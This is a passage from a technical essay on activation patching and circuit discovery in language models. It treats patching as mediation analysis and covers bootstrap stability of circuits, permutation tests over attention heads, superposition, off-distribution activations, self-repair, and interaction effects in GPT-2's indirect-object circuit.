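A few prompts can dominate an average even without normalisation. If a head has an effect of 10 on 99 prompts and 10,000 on one other, its average effect is about 110, which is far from its effect on any of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. Patching gives the exact effect for a given pair of prompts, but researchers usually want the average over all prompts of some kind and must estimate it from a sample. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

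Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of 5% of the mean, so that much variation isn't alarming in itself. But when an algorithm has to keep or discard each connection, small changes in scores can produce a different circuit.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each set of prompts and repeated the whole search on each sample. They calculated the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

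The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets instead of resamples of the old one. This is puzzling, because new samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples do. Either the datasets differed in some other way, or the bootstrap figure overstates how much circuits would change with new prompts.

Different circuits can also perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kind of token. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained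 small transformers to use different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms. But the instability that Méloux and colleagues found is still a problem. Their bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were also poor explanations of its behaviour.

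### Testing many heads at once

Gemma 2-2B has 208 attention heads. If none had an average effect and a researcher tested each separately at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would still appear significant.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used a permutation test that takes all the heads into account. The prompts show patterns of three words in which the last word repeats either the first or the second, and the model has to complete a new pattern by the same rule. The test has four steps:

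1. Measure every head's effect on 200 pairs of prompts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of its effects.
3. Recalculate each head's average and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 5,000 times. A head is significant if its original average is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

If the signs were arbitrary, the chance that any of the 208 heads passed would be only 5%. With ten examples in the prompt, 29 passed. But Wessel was looking for three kinds of head, so if each had its own test, the chance of at least one false positive in the combined list could be as high as 15%. The test also detects only large positive averages, so it misses heads that work against the right answer.

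Even a tiny effect can be statistically significant with enough prompts, so Wessel took the outputs of 16 significant heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with none. Accuracy on one rule rose from 1% to 56%. Inserting the outputs of 16 heads from outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%.

Measuring a head's effect on the same prompts used to select it makes the effect look too large, because the selection favours heads that did well on those prompts by chance. Yang, Campbell and colleagues avoided this in the ablation experiments of *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), whose method Wessel followed. They ranked the heads on 20 prompts and used 20 others to test the effect of removing them.

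Another solution is to apply the same selection step to the control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a control that inserts random vectors into every head, ranks the heads by the resulting effects, and then patches the highest-ranked heads together. If real activations do no better than random vectors, the apparent mechanism may be a response to any disturbance.

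*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) proposes a test that shuffles the labels within matched pairs of prompts and repeats the selection after each shuffle. It requires at least eight distinct pairs for selecting components and eight for evaluating them. Eight pairs allow 256 ways of assigning the labels, so the p-value can be as low as 1/256. Li and colleagues used only one pair of prompts for each dataset and task to decide which activations to study further. With one pair there are only two assignments, so this kind of test can't give a p-value below 0.5. They later tested their choices on many more sentences, but those tests can't show whether another position would have worked better.

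*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also tests whole circuits. It removes the circuit and uses a permutation test to check whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's. If it is, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task.

Even a significant effect may not come from anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analyses linked regions of a dead salmon's brain to social emotions. The paper warns that causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A head in such a network could pass a permutation test if its weights happened to push the outcome in the same direction on most pairs. The early studies of gender and agreement guarded against this by repeating their measurements on GPT-2 with random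 weights.

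## Which assumptions networks satisfy and which they break, from 2023

Patching a head gives an exact number for a given pair of prompts, but interpreting it still requires assumptions, as it does in studies of people. A network satisfies some of these assumptions by construction and breaks others.

### What access to the model settles

Researchers studying a network don't need to assume cross-world independence, because they can compute the mixed outcome for each pair of prompts. Earlier runs don't change the network, so patching amounts to a crossover trial without carryover, which Robins and Greenland thought was rarely possible.

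Access to the model removes other obstacles too. The code fixes the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Researchers can calculate a path-specific effect even when there is a recanting witness. If the network computes its probabilities deterministically, Pearl's error terms are absent. Since the researcher sets the mediator on a fixed prompt, no hidden cause can influence both the mediator and the outcome.

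*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes causal analysis of neural networks as almost the opposite of most causal analysis. Researchers know a network's causal model completely, but it has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning.

### Mediators that carry several concepts

Nobody designed a neuron to stand for anything, whereas a psychologist who measures confidence with a questionnaire knows what it is supposed to measure. One neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, to use an example from the survey by Mueller and colleagues. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, so most neurons contribute to several concepts.

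Suppose two neurons together represent gender g and tense t:

neuron 1 = g + t

neuron 2 = g − t

Later layers recover gender as half the sum of the two neurons' activations and tense as half their difference. Let gender g be 1 for the nurse prompt and −1 for the man prompt, and let tense t be 1 for both, since both use "said". The neurons' activations are then 2 and 0 on the nurse prompt, and 0 and −2 on the man prompt.

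If we run the nurse prompt and give neuron 1 its value from the man prompt, both neurons are 0. The gender and tense that later layers receive are then also 0. The patch has moved gender only halfway to its value in the man prompt and has erased the tense, although both prompts have the same tense. The NIE of neuron 1 is still calculated correctly, but it isn't the effect of gender. Patching the sum of the neurons, which is a direction, would change only gender.

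The survey compares the main choices of mediator:

| Mediator | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | Holds too much information to interpret |
| Single neuron or head | Belongs to the model itself, and researchers can test each one | Usually has several roles |
| Set of neurons | Can capture a concept spread over several neurons | Too many possible sets, which may still mix concepts |
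| Direction or larger subspace | Often corresponds to one concept | There are infinitely many, and training a tool to find one may produce a concept the model doesn't use |

Mueller and colleagues base the choice of mediator on the purpose of the analysis. A whole layer may be enough for finding where to edit a model. They consider directions in activation space a good starting point for explaining a behaviour. But directions may miss some features, because some networks represent a feature by a vector's length, regardless of its direction.

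### Activations the model never produces

In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 is 0 on the man prompt and neuron 2 is 0 on the nurse prompt, so the inserted value and the remaining value are each ordinary on their own. But perhaps no text makes both neurons 0 at once.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching almost unavoidably produces combinations of values that don't occur naturally. If the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

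Three methods that researchers use on language models also produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. These methods were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search, which trains a transformation to find directions that match a hypothesised variable.

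The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. To show how it can do harm, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns a vector of four numbers to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The natural vectors are these:

- **Class A:** (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- **Class B:** (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. It is inactive for all four vectors. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's result is then 0.5, so it becomes active. The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but through a unit that it never uses to recognise A.

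The intervention also turns the other B vector into an A, but this time through a unit that one of the natural A vectors uses. The same intervention can therefore be misleading for one input and reasonable for another. Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered activations back into the region between natural ones, and in this example the network then no longer answers A. But the nearest point in that region is the average of the two natural A vectors, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either, so averaging natural activations can produce an unnatural one.

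An artificial activation may also look harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the artificial activation leads to a third answer once a signal from the context exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations no signal below 1 has that effect.

The mediation formula has a similar requirement, called positivity, that each mediator value occur under both treatments. A researcher may notice when the data lack a combination of treatment and mediator value, but a network produces an output for any combination. The NIE is by definition the effect of such a combination, so an unusual one doesn't make the NIE wrong, but it does make it weaker evidence of how the model processes ordinary text.

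Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the search for directions to keep altered activations close to natural ones with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In simulations, directions found with less divergence also worked better on new classes. They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating an unused pathway but does not eliminate it.

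### Self-repair

Mediation analysis assumes that setting one variable leaves the rules that determine all the others unchanged. Patching satisfies this exactly, because the weights stay the same. However, the outputs of later components can change, and these changes may offset the patch's effect.

McGrath and colleagues studied a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they compared how much its output adds directly to the score of the most probable next word with how much that score falls when they replace the output with one from another prompt. On 1,209 factual prompts, the fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the original output.

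When researchers replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the leading word. They called this increase the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which tend to lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup components, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

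*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the score.

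Part of this happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes every remaining contribution larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider the figure rough. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M contributed most, the remaining contributions grew in 91% of cases when they substituted the head's output from other text, and in every case when they substituted zero.

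Another part of the apparent self-repair comes from later components that normally cancel part of an earlier component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both changes, so the score falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage, but no other component has started doing what the head did.

Such opposition is common even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families partly reversed what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues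 that compensation in general is the release of opposition already present before the ablation.

In the example with a score of 1 and a response of −0.7, the correct effect of removing the head is 0.3, because that effect includes the response of later components. Path patching can hold those components fixed, which would give 1. A researcher who reports only the 0.3 may wrongly conclude that the head contributes little.

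### Duplicate causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to show how removing a cause can have no measurable effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one cause at a time suggests that neither rock broke it. Similarly, two neurons might each bring a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one makes hardly any difference.

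In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. The name mover heads in GPT-2 and their backups are a partial example. Mueller thinks simple ablation would find the cause that acted but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, ablating the cause that acted doesn't change the output, so ablation misses both.

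Mueller recommends also adding a cause where it is absent. If nobody throws a rock in the original run, adding either of two throws breaks the bottle. Denoising reveals duplicate heads in the same way, but it fails for components that only have an effect together.

It is unclear how often exact duplicates occur. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated them in a large language model when he wrote. Several components often push the output in the same direction, but their effects usually add up, so each one remains detectable.

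His other problem is that dependence is not always transitive along a chain of causes. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life.

The example fits the definitions of mediation analysis. Let the input be the boulder, the mediator ducking, and the outcome 1 if the hiker lives:

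| | Hiker doesn't duck | Hiker ducks |
|---|---|---|
| **No boulder** | 1 | 1 |
| **Boulder** | 0 | 1 |

With no boulder as the reference, the total effect is 0 and the NDE is −1. The NIE is 0 because making the hiker duck when there is no boulder doesn't affect survival, but the TIE is 1 because preventing the hiker from ducking when there is a boulder is fatal. A search that relied on the NIE would miss the mediator.

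Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee causation is transitive along a chain from A through B to C. A must be able to give B every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must pass through B. Single neurons and heads rarely meet the second condition because information can bypass them through the residual stream, but the whole stream after a layer does meet it.

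A circuit that includes only components with a large effect on the final output can therefore omit steps that produce that output. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. One feature in its attention layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show what activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome. He found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2.

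The new search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts used rather than how the model counts. Including every local cause would soon make a circuit unreadable. Mueller suggests using more varied texts to exclude features relevant to only a few of them.

### Confounding through the choice of prompts

Setting the mediator removes confounding for a given pair of prompts, but doesn't guarantee that the prompts differ only in the concept of interest. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and removes the profession. A component with a large NIE could be responding to either change.

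*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) points out that some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others. If toxic replies come mostly from political prompts, a search for components that produce toxic language may instead find components that respond to politics.

The researchers collected replies from two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, to prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. They divided the prompts into three topics and estimated how much of the effect on toxicity passed through each feed-forward block. After they adjusted for topic, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the blocks, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it seems without the adjustment.

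The study is only weak evidence for this. Fotouhi and colleagues reweighted ordinary runs, as an epidemiologist might reweight patient records, instead of changing any activation. This method again requires positivity, which is hard to meet because a prompt determines its activations. They acknowledge the problem and compressed both the prompts and the activations to reduce it. Toxicity rates also differed little between topics, ranging from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini.

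Their causal graph is also questionable because it has an arrow from topic to reply that bypasses the prompt. A language model responds only to the text it receives, so topic can influence the reply only through the prompt. In practice, a set of toxic prompts may also differ from a set of harmless ones in topic, length or style. Researchers can change these features separately and patch each pair of prompts, which is more reliable than adjusting for the features afterwards.

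### The problems of psychology, one by one

Many of these problems have counterparts in the record of mediation by regression.

| Problem in studies of people | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Nobody can observe the mixed outcome | Solved, because researchers can compute it |
| A hidden cause influences both mediator and outcome | Solved for each pair of prompts, but the prompts may differ in more than one way |
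| The order of cause and effect is uncertain | Solved by the code |
| Measurements of the mediator contain noise | Solved, but what the activation represents is uncertain |
| A manipulation changes more than the mediator, as when praise also improves mood | Remains for neurons and heads that carry several concepts |
| Some combinations of treatment and mediator never occur | Remains, and is easier to overlook |
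| Opposing effects cancel | Remains, though researchers can measure paths separately |
| An average hides differences between people | Remains for prompts, though researchers can inspect each one |

In the coaching example, regression attributed 6 exam points to confidence even though confidence had no effect. This kind of error, the most serious in the older studies, can't occur in a patching experiment. If patching a head changes the model's output, the change in the head's output caused that difference. The researcher may still be wrong about which concept the head carries, or about whether the head plays the same role on ordinary text.

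A null result is much less reliable because backup components, opposing layers and duplicate causes can all hide a component's influence, just as opposing paths hid the effects of intelligence on the assembly line. Researchers studying a network can look for this hidden influence by changing several components at once, which is rarely possible with people.

### Good enough for finding components

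Many researchers only want to know which components matter, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not measure its exact effect. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. If a head's effect would be 10 without self-repair, and self-repair hides 70% of it, the remaining 3 still stands out among heads with effects of 0.1. McGrath and colleagues also expect automated searches to retain some signal, because compensation is usually incomplete.

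Critics of patching make similar concessions. Grant and colleagues think that large enough sets of test interventions can be enough for many practical projects, even if a complete account of a network needs better methods. Mueller still considers counterfactual interventions the most useful approach, because they are easy to perform on a network and the alternatives make it harder to tell causes from correlations.

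This is a good defence of patching for single heads on varied text, where Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is incomplete. It is less convincing for narrow tasks like the indirect-object one, where knocking out the name movers had little effect. Rushing and Nanda accept that self-repair can be complete in such cases and can put borderline components on the wrong side of a threshold.

Mueller also objects that the missing components may not be a random selection. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, searches will keep missing the same kinds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) partly remedies this by removing a set of components already found, then looking for others whose ablation now has a larger effect.

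## Interaction between a component and the rest of the network

A head interacts with other heads if its effect grows when they are removed. In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compared such arrangements to logic gates to explain why noising and denoising give different results. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

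### One head in four kinds of gate

Suppose two heads both output 0 on the reference prompt x and 1 on the changed prompt x', and a later component combines their outputs into the outcome. The mediator M is one of the two heads.

| Later component | Y(x) | Y(x, M(x')) | Y(x', M(x)) | Y(x') | NIE | TIE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND gate** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **OR gate** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
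| **Average of the two heads** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **1 if exactly one head is 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The NIE misses the heads of the AND gate, and the TIE misses those of the OR gate. In the last row, the same change in the head raises the outcome on one prompt and lowers it on the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe such a reversal in a medical study, where alcohol seemed to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

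Real components are rarely this clear-cut, but the same subtraction works for any four outcomes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of several language models. They claim that the natural indirect effect contains interaction, but they use "natural indirect effect" to mean the TIE.

### A route around every component

Interaction needs a second route from input to output, like the direct arrow from drug to recovery. In a transformer, the residual stream gives every component one. After the attention heads of a layer in GPT-2 small have done their work, the stream is

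stream = incoming stream + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12

For any one of these heads, the other twelve terms are a bypass that carries information about the input to later layers without going through the head. A feed-forward block only adds to the stream it reads, so that stream is its bypass.

Let h be the head's output and r the sum of the other terms. Later layers receive only the sum r + h, so the outcome is some function Ψ of that sum. Suppose that each term is a single number, that Ψ squares its input, and that going from x to x' raises h from 1 to 3 and r from 1 to 2. The four runs give these outcomes:

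| | Head as on x (h = 1) | Head as on x' (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest as on x (r = 1)** | Y(x) = 2² = 4 | Y(x, M(x')) = 4² = 16 |
| **Rest as on x' (r = 2)** | Y(x', M(x)) = 3² = 9 | Y(x') = 5² = 25 |

The NIE is 16 − 4 = 12 and the TIE is 25 − 9 = 16, so the interaction is 4. The head's output changes by 2 in both cases, but the change has a larger effect where the curve is steeper.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If δ_M is the change in the mediator and δ_B the change in the bypass, then

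interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the curvature of Ψ, the rate at which its slopes change, averaged over the region between the four runs. The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. The NIE and the TIE are effects of the same step δ_M from two starting points that lie δ_B apart, so they differ only if the slope changes between those points. In the example the curvature is 2 everywhere, and 2 · 2 · 1 = 4. The formula also gives an upper bound:

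|interaction| ≤ length of δ_M · length of δ_B · largest curvature in the region

There is no interaction if the mediator or the bypass stays the same, or if the later layers add the effects of the two. The later layers here include the calculation of the outcome, so measuring a ratio of probabilities can add nonlinearity.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that interaction has been present in every activation patching study. But whether a given result includes it depends on which prompt is the reference. Swapping the prompts turns the NIE into the negative of the TIE, while the interaction itself stays the same.

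### When the two effects agree

The bound may explain why the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect in the 2020 GPT-2 gender study. The Winobias prompts differed only in whether they used "she" or "he", so the activations of the heads and their bypasses probably changed little, which would keep the interaction small.

To test how much interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their average NIE and again by their average TIE. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical. In GPT-2 small, they found these correlations:

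| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a year later than a given one | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, with unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the indirect-object task with unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year task.

The two indirect-object rows are the best evidence that the choice of prompts matters, because the model and the task are the same in both. The other rows fit the explanation less well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues count the year task among those with substantially different prompts, but the version they describe in an appendix changes only the last two digits of the first year. A small change in the text evidently doesn't guarantee that the two rankings agree. The bound depends on distances between activations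 and on curvature, and neither can be inferred from the number of changed words.

The correlation of 0.603 is compatible with the 2020 result, in which the TIE was on average only about 4% larger than the NIE. A rank correlation gives heads with almost no effect as much weight as the important ones, and tiny differences can change the order of those weak heads. In addition, the 2020 study replaced only attention weights, and replacing a head's whole output may change more.

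Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the inserted activations of six heads gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This supports the formula, but the indirect effects grow with that distance too. The interaction is small compared with the NIE when the bypass changes little. In the squaring example, the interaction is a third of the NIE. Halving the head's change gives an NIE of 5 and an interaction of 2, which is 40% of the NIE. Halving the bypass's change instead leaves the NIE at 12 and gives an interaction of 2, which is 17%.

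Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from short programs, because they then know the correct circuit. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interaction can therefore arise only if an operation combines the mediator with something else that the change of input affects, for example by comparing two counts. Of 129 such programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any mediator or pair of inputs. A method that does well on them may still fail on a language model, where the direction of patching can change which components look important.

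### Heads that one effect misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small more closely, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their reference x is the prompt with three unrelated names, and x' is the ordinary prompt about Mary and John. The NIE is how much the right name's lead rises when a head's output on the ordinary prompt is inserted into the unrelated prompt's run. The TIE is how much the lead falls when that output is removed from the ordinary prompt's run. The table shows one or two heads of each main kind, with their ranks among the 144 heads from most positive to most negative.

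| Head | Role | NIE (rank) | TIE (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9-6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10-10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8-6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5-5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4-11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
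| 10-7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9-9 raises the correct name's lead more than any other head when inserted alone, but removing it lowers the model's performance only slightly because the rest of the network compensates. Removing head 9-6 even improves performance.

The heads that detect the repeated name, or pass that information on, show the opposite pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the unrelated prompt contains no repetition for these heads to detect or pass on. The choice of names may also matter. If the outcome is always Mary's score minus John's, redirecting the name movers in a prompt about Alice, Tom and Paul can have little effect on that difference, because the prompt contains neither Mary nor John to copy.

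Each ranking therefore misses different heads. Ranking by the TIE moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from places 4–12 down to places 15–128, though three of them remain in the top 26, which is the size of the circuit. Ranking by the NIE leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads out of the top 26. The NIE ranking misses more of the circuit overall. By the published ranks, its top 26 heads include 14 of the circuit's heads, compared with 19 for the TIE.

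Some of the omissions come from ranking by signed values. Head 9-6 ranks 142nd by TIE because its effect is strongly negative, but it would rank ninth by absolute value. The NIE also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

### Interaction between components

The interaction in the table is between one head and everything else. To find out which other heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads in pairs, running the ordinary prompt and inserting outputs from the unrelated one. For heads A and B,

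joint effect = TIE of A + TIE of B + cross-interaction of A and B

The cross-interaction is the amount by which either head's effect changes once the other has been replaced. For two heads that feed an OR gate it is 1, because replacing one leaves the output unchanged and replacing both lowers it by 1. For an AND gate it is −1, because replacing both lowers the output no more than replacing one. These signs are the reverse of those in the gate table because the effects are now measured as losses from the changed prompt instead of gains from the reference prompt.

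In a larger set of components, every pair, triple and bigger group contributes its own interaction term. The 26 heads of the circuit have more than 67 million such terms, so measuring each head separately can't be expected to predict their combined effect.

The S-inhibition heads depend on the nine heads that detect the repetition. All 36 pairs between the two kinds had negative cross-interaction, meaning that each head matters less once the other is gone, as in an AND gate. Positive cross-interaction is harder to interpret because it doesn't always indicate a backup. Head 10-2 is a backup, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the three name movers have been replaced. But the S-inhibition heads also have positive cross-interaction with the negative name movers, because the negative name movers do less harm without them. For example, without S-inhibition head 8-6, the harm done by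 negative name mover 10-7 falls by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

A head's own interaction doesn't show which of these relationships it has. For example, replacing the name movers hardly changes the effects of three of the four backup heads that resemble them, and increases the effect of the fourth, 10-6, by only about 0.10. Yet all four have negative interaction, which might suggest that they stand in for the name movers.

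Whole groups of components can interact in the same way. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 on average, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the 26 lowered the lead more on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has also been replaced, because they then push the output towards the wrong name. A standard test of a circuit replaces only the heads outside it, so it would measure the drop of 1.44 but miss the reversal.

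Feed-forward blocks also interact. In the year task, replacing the outputs of block 1 with their average over the reference prompts lowered the outcome by 0.374, and doing the same to block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Block 2 apparently performs some of the same function as block 1, so testing them separately understates their importance.

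### An equation without the interaction

The interaction term can also get lost in a derivation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, use mediation analysis to speed up models that process images and text. Such a model may turn one image into thousands of tokens, and their method discards those with the least estimated effect on the answer. They define the natural direct and indirect effects as Pearl does, and write that under cross-world independence

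TE = NDE + NIE

The patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug is a counterexample. With M = x and Y = x + M + 2xM, the total effect is 4 and the NDE and NIE are 1 each, which leaves an interaction of 2. Cross-world independence still holds, because M(x) is always 0 and M(x') is always 1, and a constant is independent of everything. The result is the same if patients also take a random number of tablets for unrelated reasons, because the drug still adds one tablet and the interaction is still 2 for every patient.

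Cross-world independence helps researchers estimate a mixed outcome from data on people, but it doesn't make the effects add up. Zheng and colleagues also call cross-world independence the composition assumption, but composition says that Y(x) equals Y(x, M(x)), which leads to TE = NDE + TIE. Replacing the TIE with the NIE in that equation requires the average interaction to be zero, and nothing in a transformer guarantees this.

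The mistake probably does little damage to the method. The method scores a token by multiplying the output's sensitivity to a hidden state by the estimated change in that state when the token is removed. It never adds the NDE to the NIE. In a test that kept 128 of 576 image tokens, leaving out the mediation step lowered the average benchmark score only from 63.2 to 63.0.

### Searching for sets of components

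If components interact, the best set may not consist of the components with the largest separate effects. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for a set directly. They first patched pairs of heads and pairs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, and found that some pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects.

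Trying every set is impossible, so they give each component a dial m between 0 and 1:

output used = (1 − m) · the component's own output + m · its output on the other prompt

At 0 the component runs normally, and at 1 it is fully patched. Gradient descent turns all the dials at once to increase the joint effect. It also has to keep a penalty low:

penalty = λ₁ · sum of m + λ₂ · sum of m(1 − m)

The first part favours small sets. The second is zero for dials at 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it discourages half-patched components. Both weights grow during the search, which stops when few enough dials are above 0.5. Davies and colleagues had used a similar method in 2023.

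The search gained little for attention heads. When it chose 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium on Winobias, their joint effect was 0.381, compared with 0.374 for top-k and 0.391 for greedy selection. These small differences fit the 2020 finding that the separate effects of heads nearly add up to their joint effect. The search took about 5 minutes, while greedy selection took almost 17 hours.

Neurons gave a very different result. The table shows joint effects in GPT-2 small on the profession prompts.

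| Share of neurons | Top-k | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| Up to 10% | 127.3 | 1,320 |
| Up to 15% | 140.8 | 8,655 |

Yan and colleagues take such figures as a sign that their method is better at identifying critical neurons. But in the 2020 study, replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" had a total effect of only 112 in this model, and the set of up to 10% of neurons has almost twelve times that effect. The search can reach such values by choosing neurons that raise the ratio and omitting those that lower it, and it may create combinations of activations that no text produces. The result shows how far an intervention could push the model's preference between "he" and "she", rather than how the noun normally changes it. A search for the smallest set that reproduces the total effect would be closer to a mediation analysis.

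Gradient search can also select a poor set of components. With 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B on Winogender, it scored 0.366, while simple top-k selection scored 0.450. Even when the set is good, the search doesn't show which components depend on one another.

### Remove it or report it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues see the appeal of removing interaction from the results. Researchers who want a modular explanation, in which each component has a role of its own, have to separate that role from whatever depends on the rest of the network. But the available ways of doing this all lose something:

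- Reporting only the NIE drops most of the heads that detect the repeated name.
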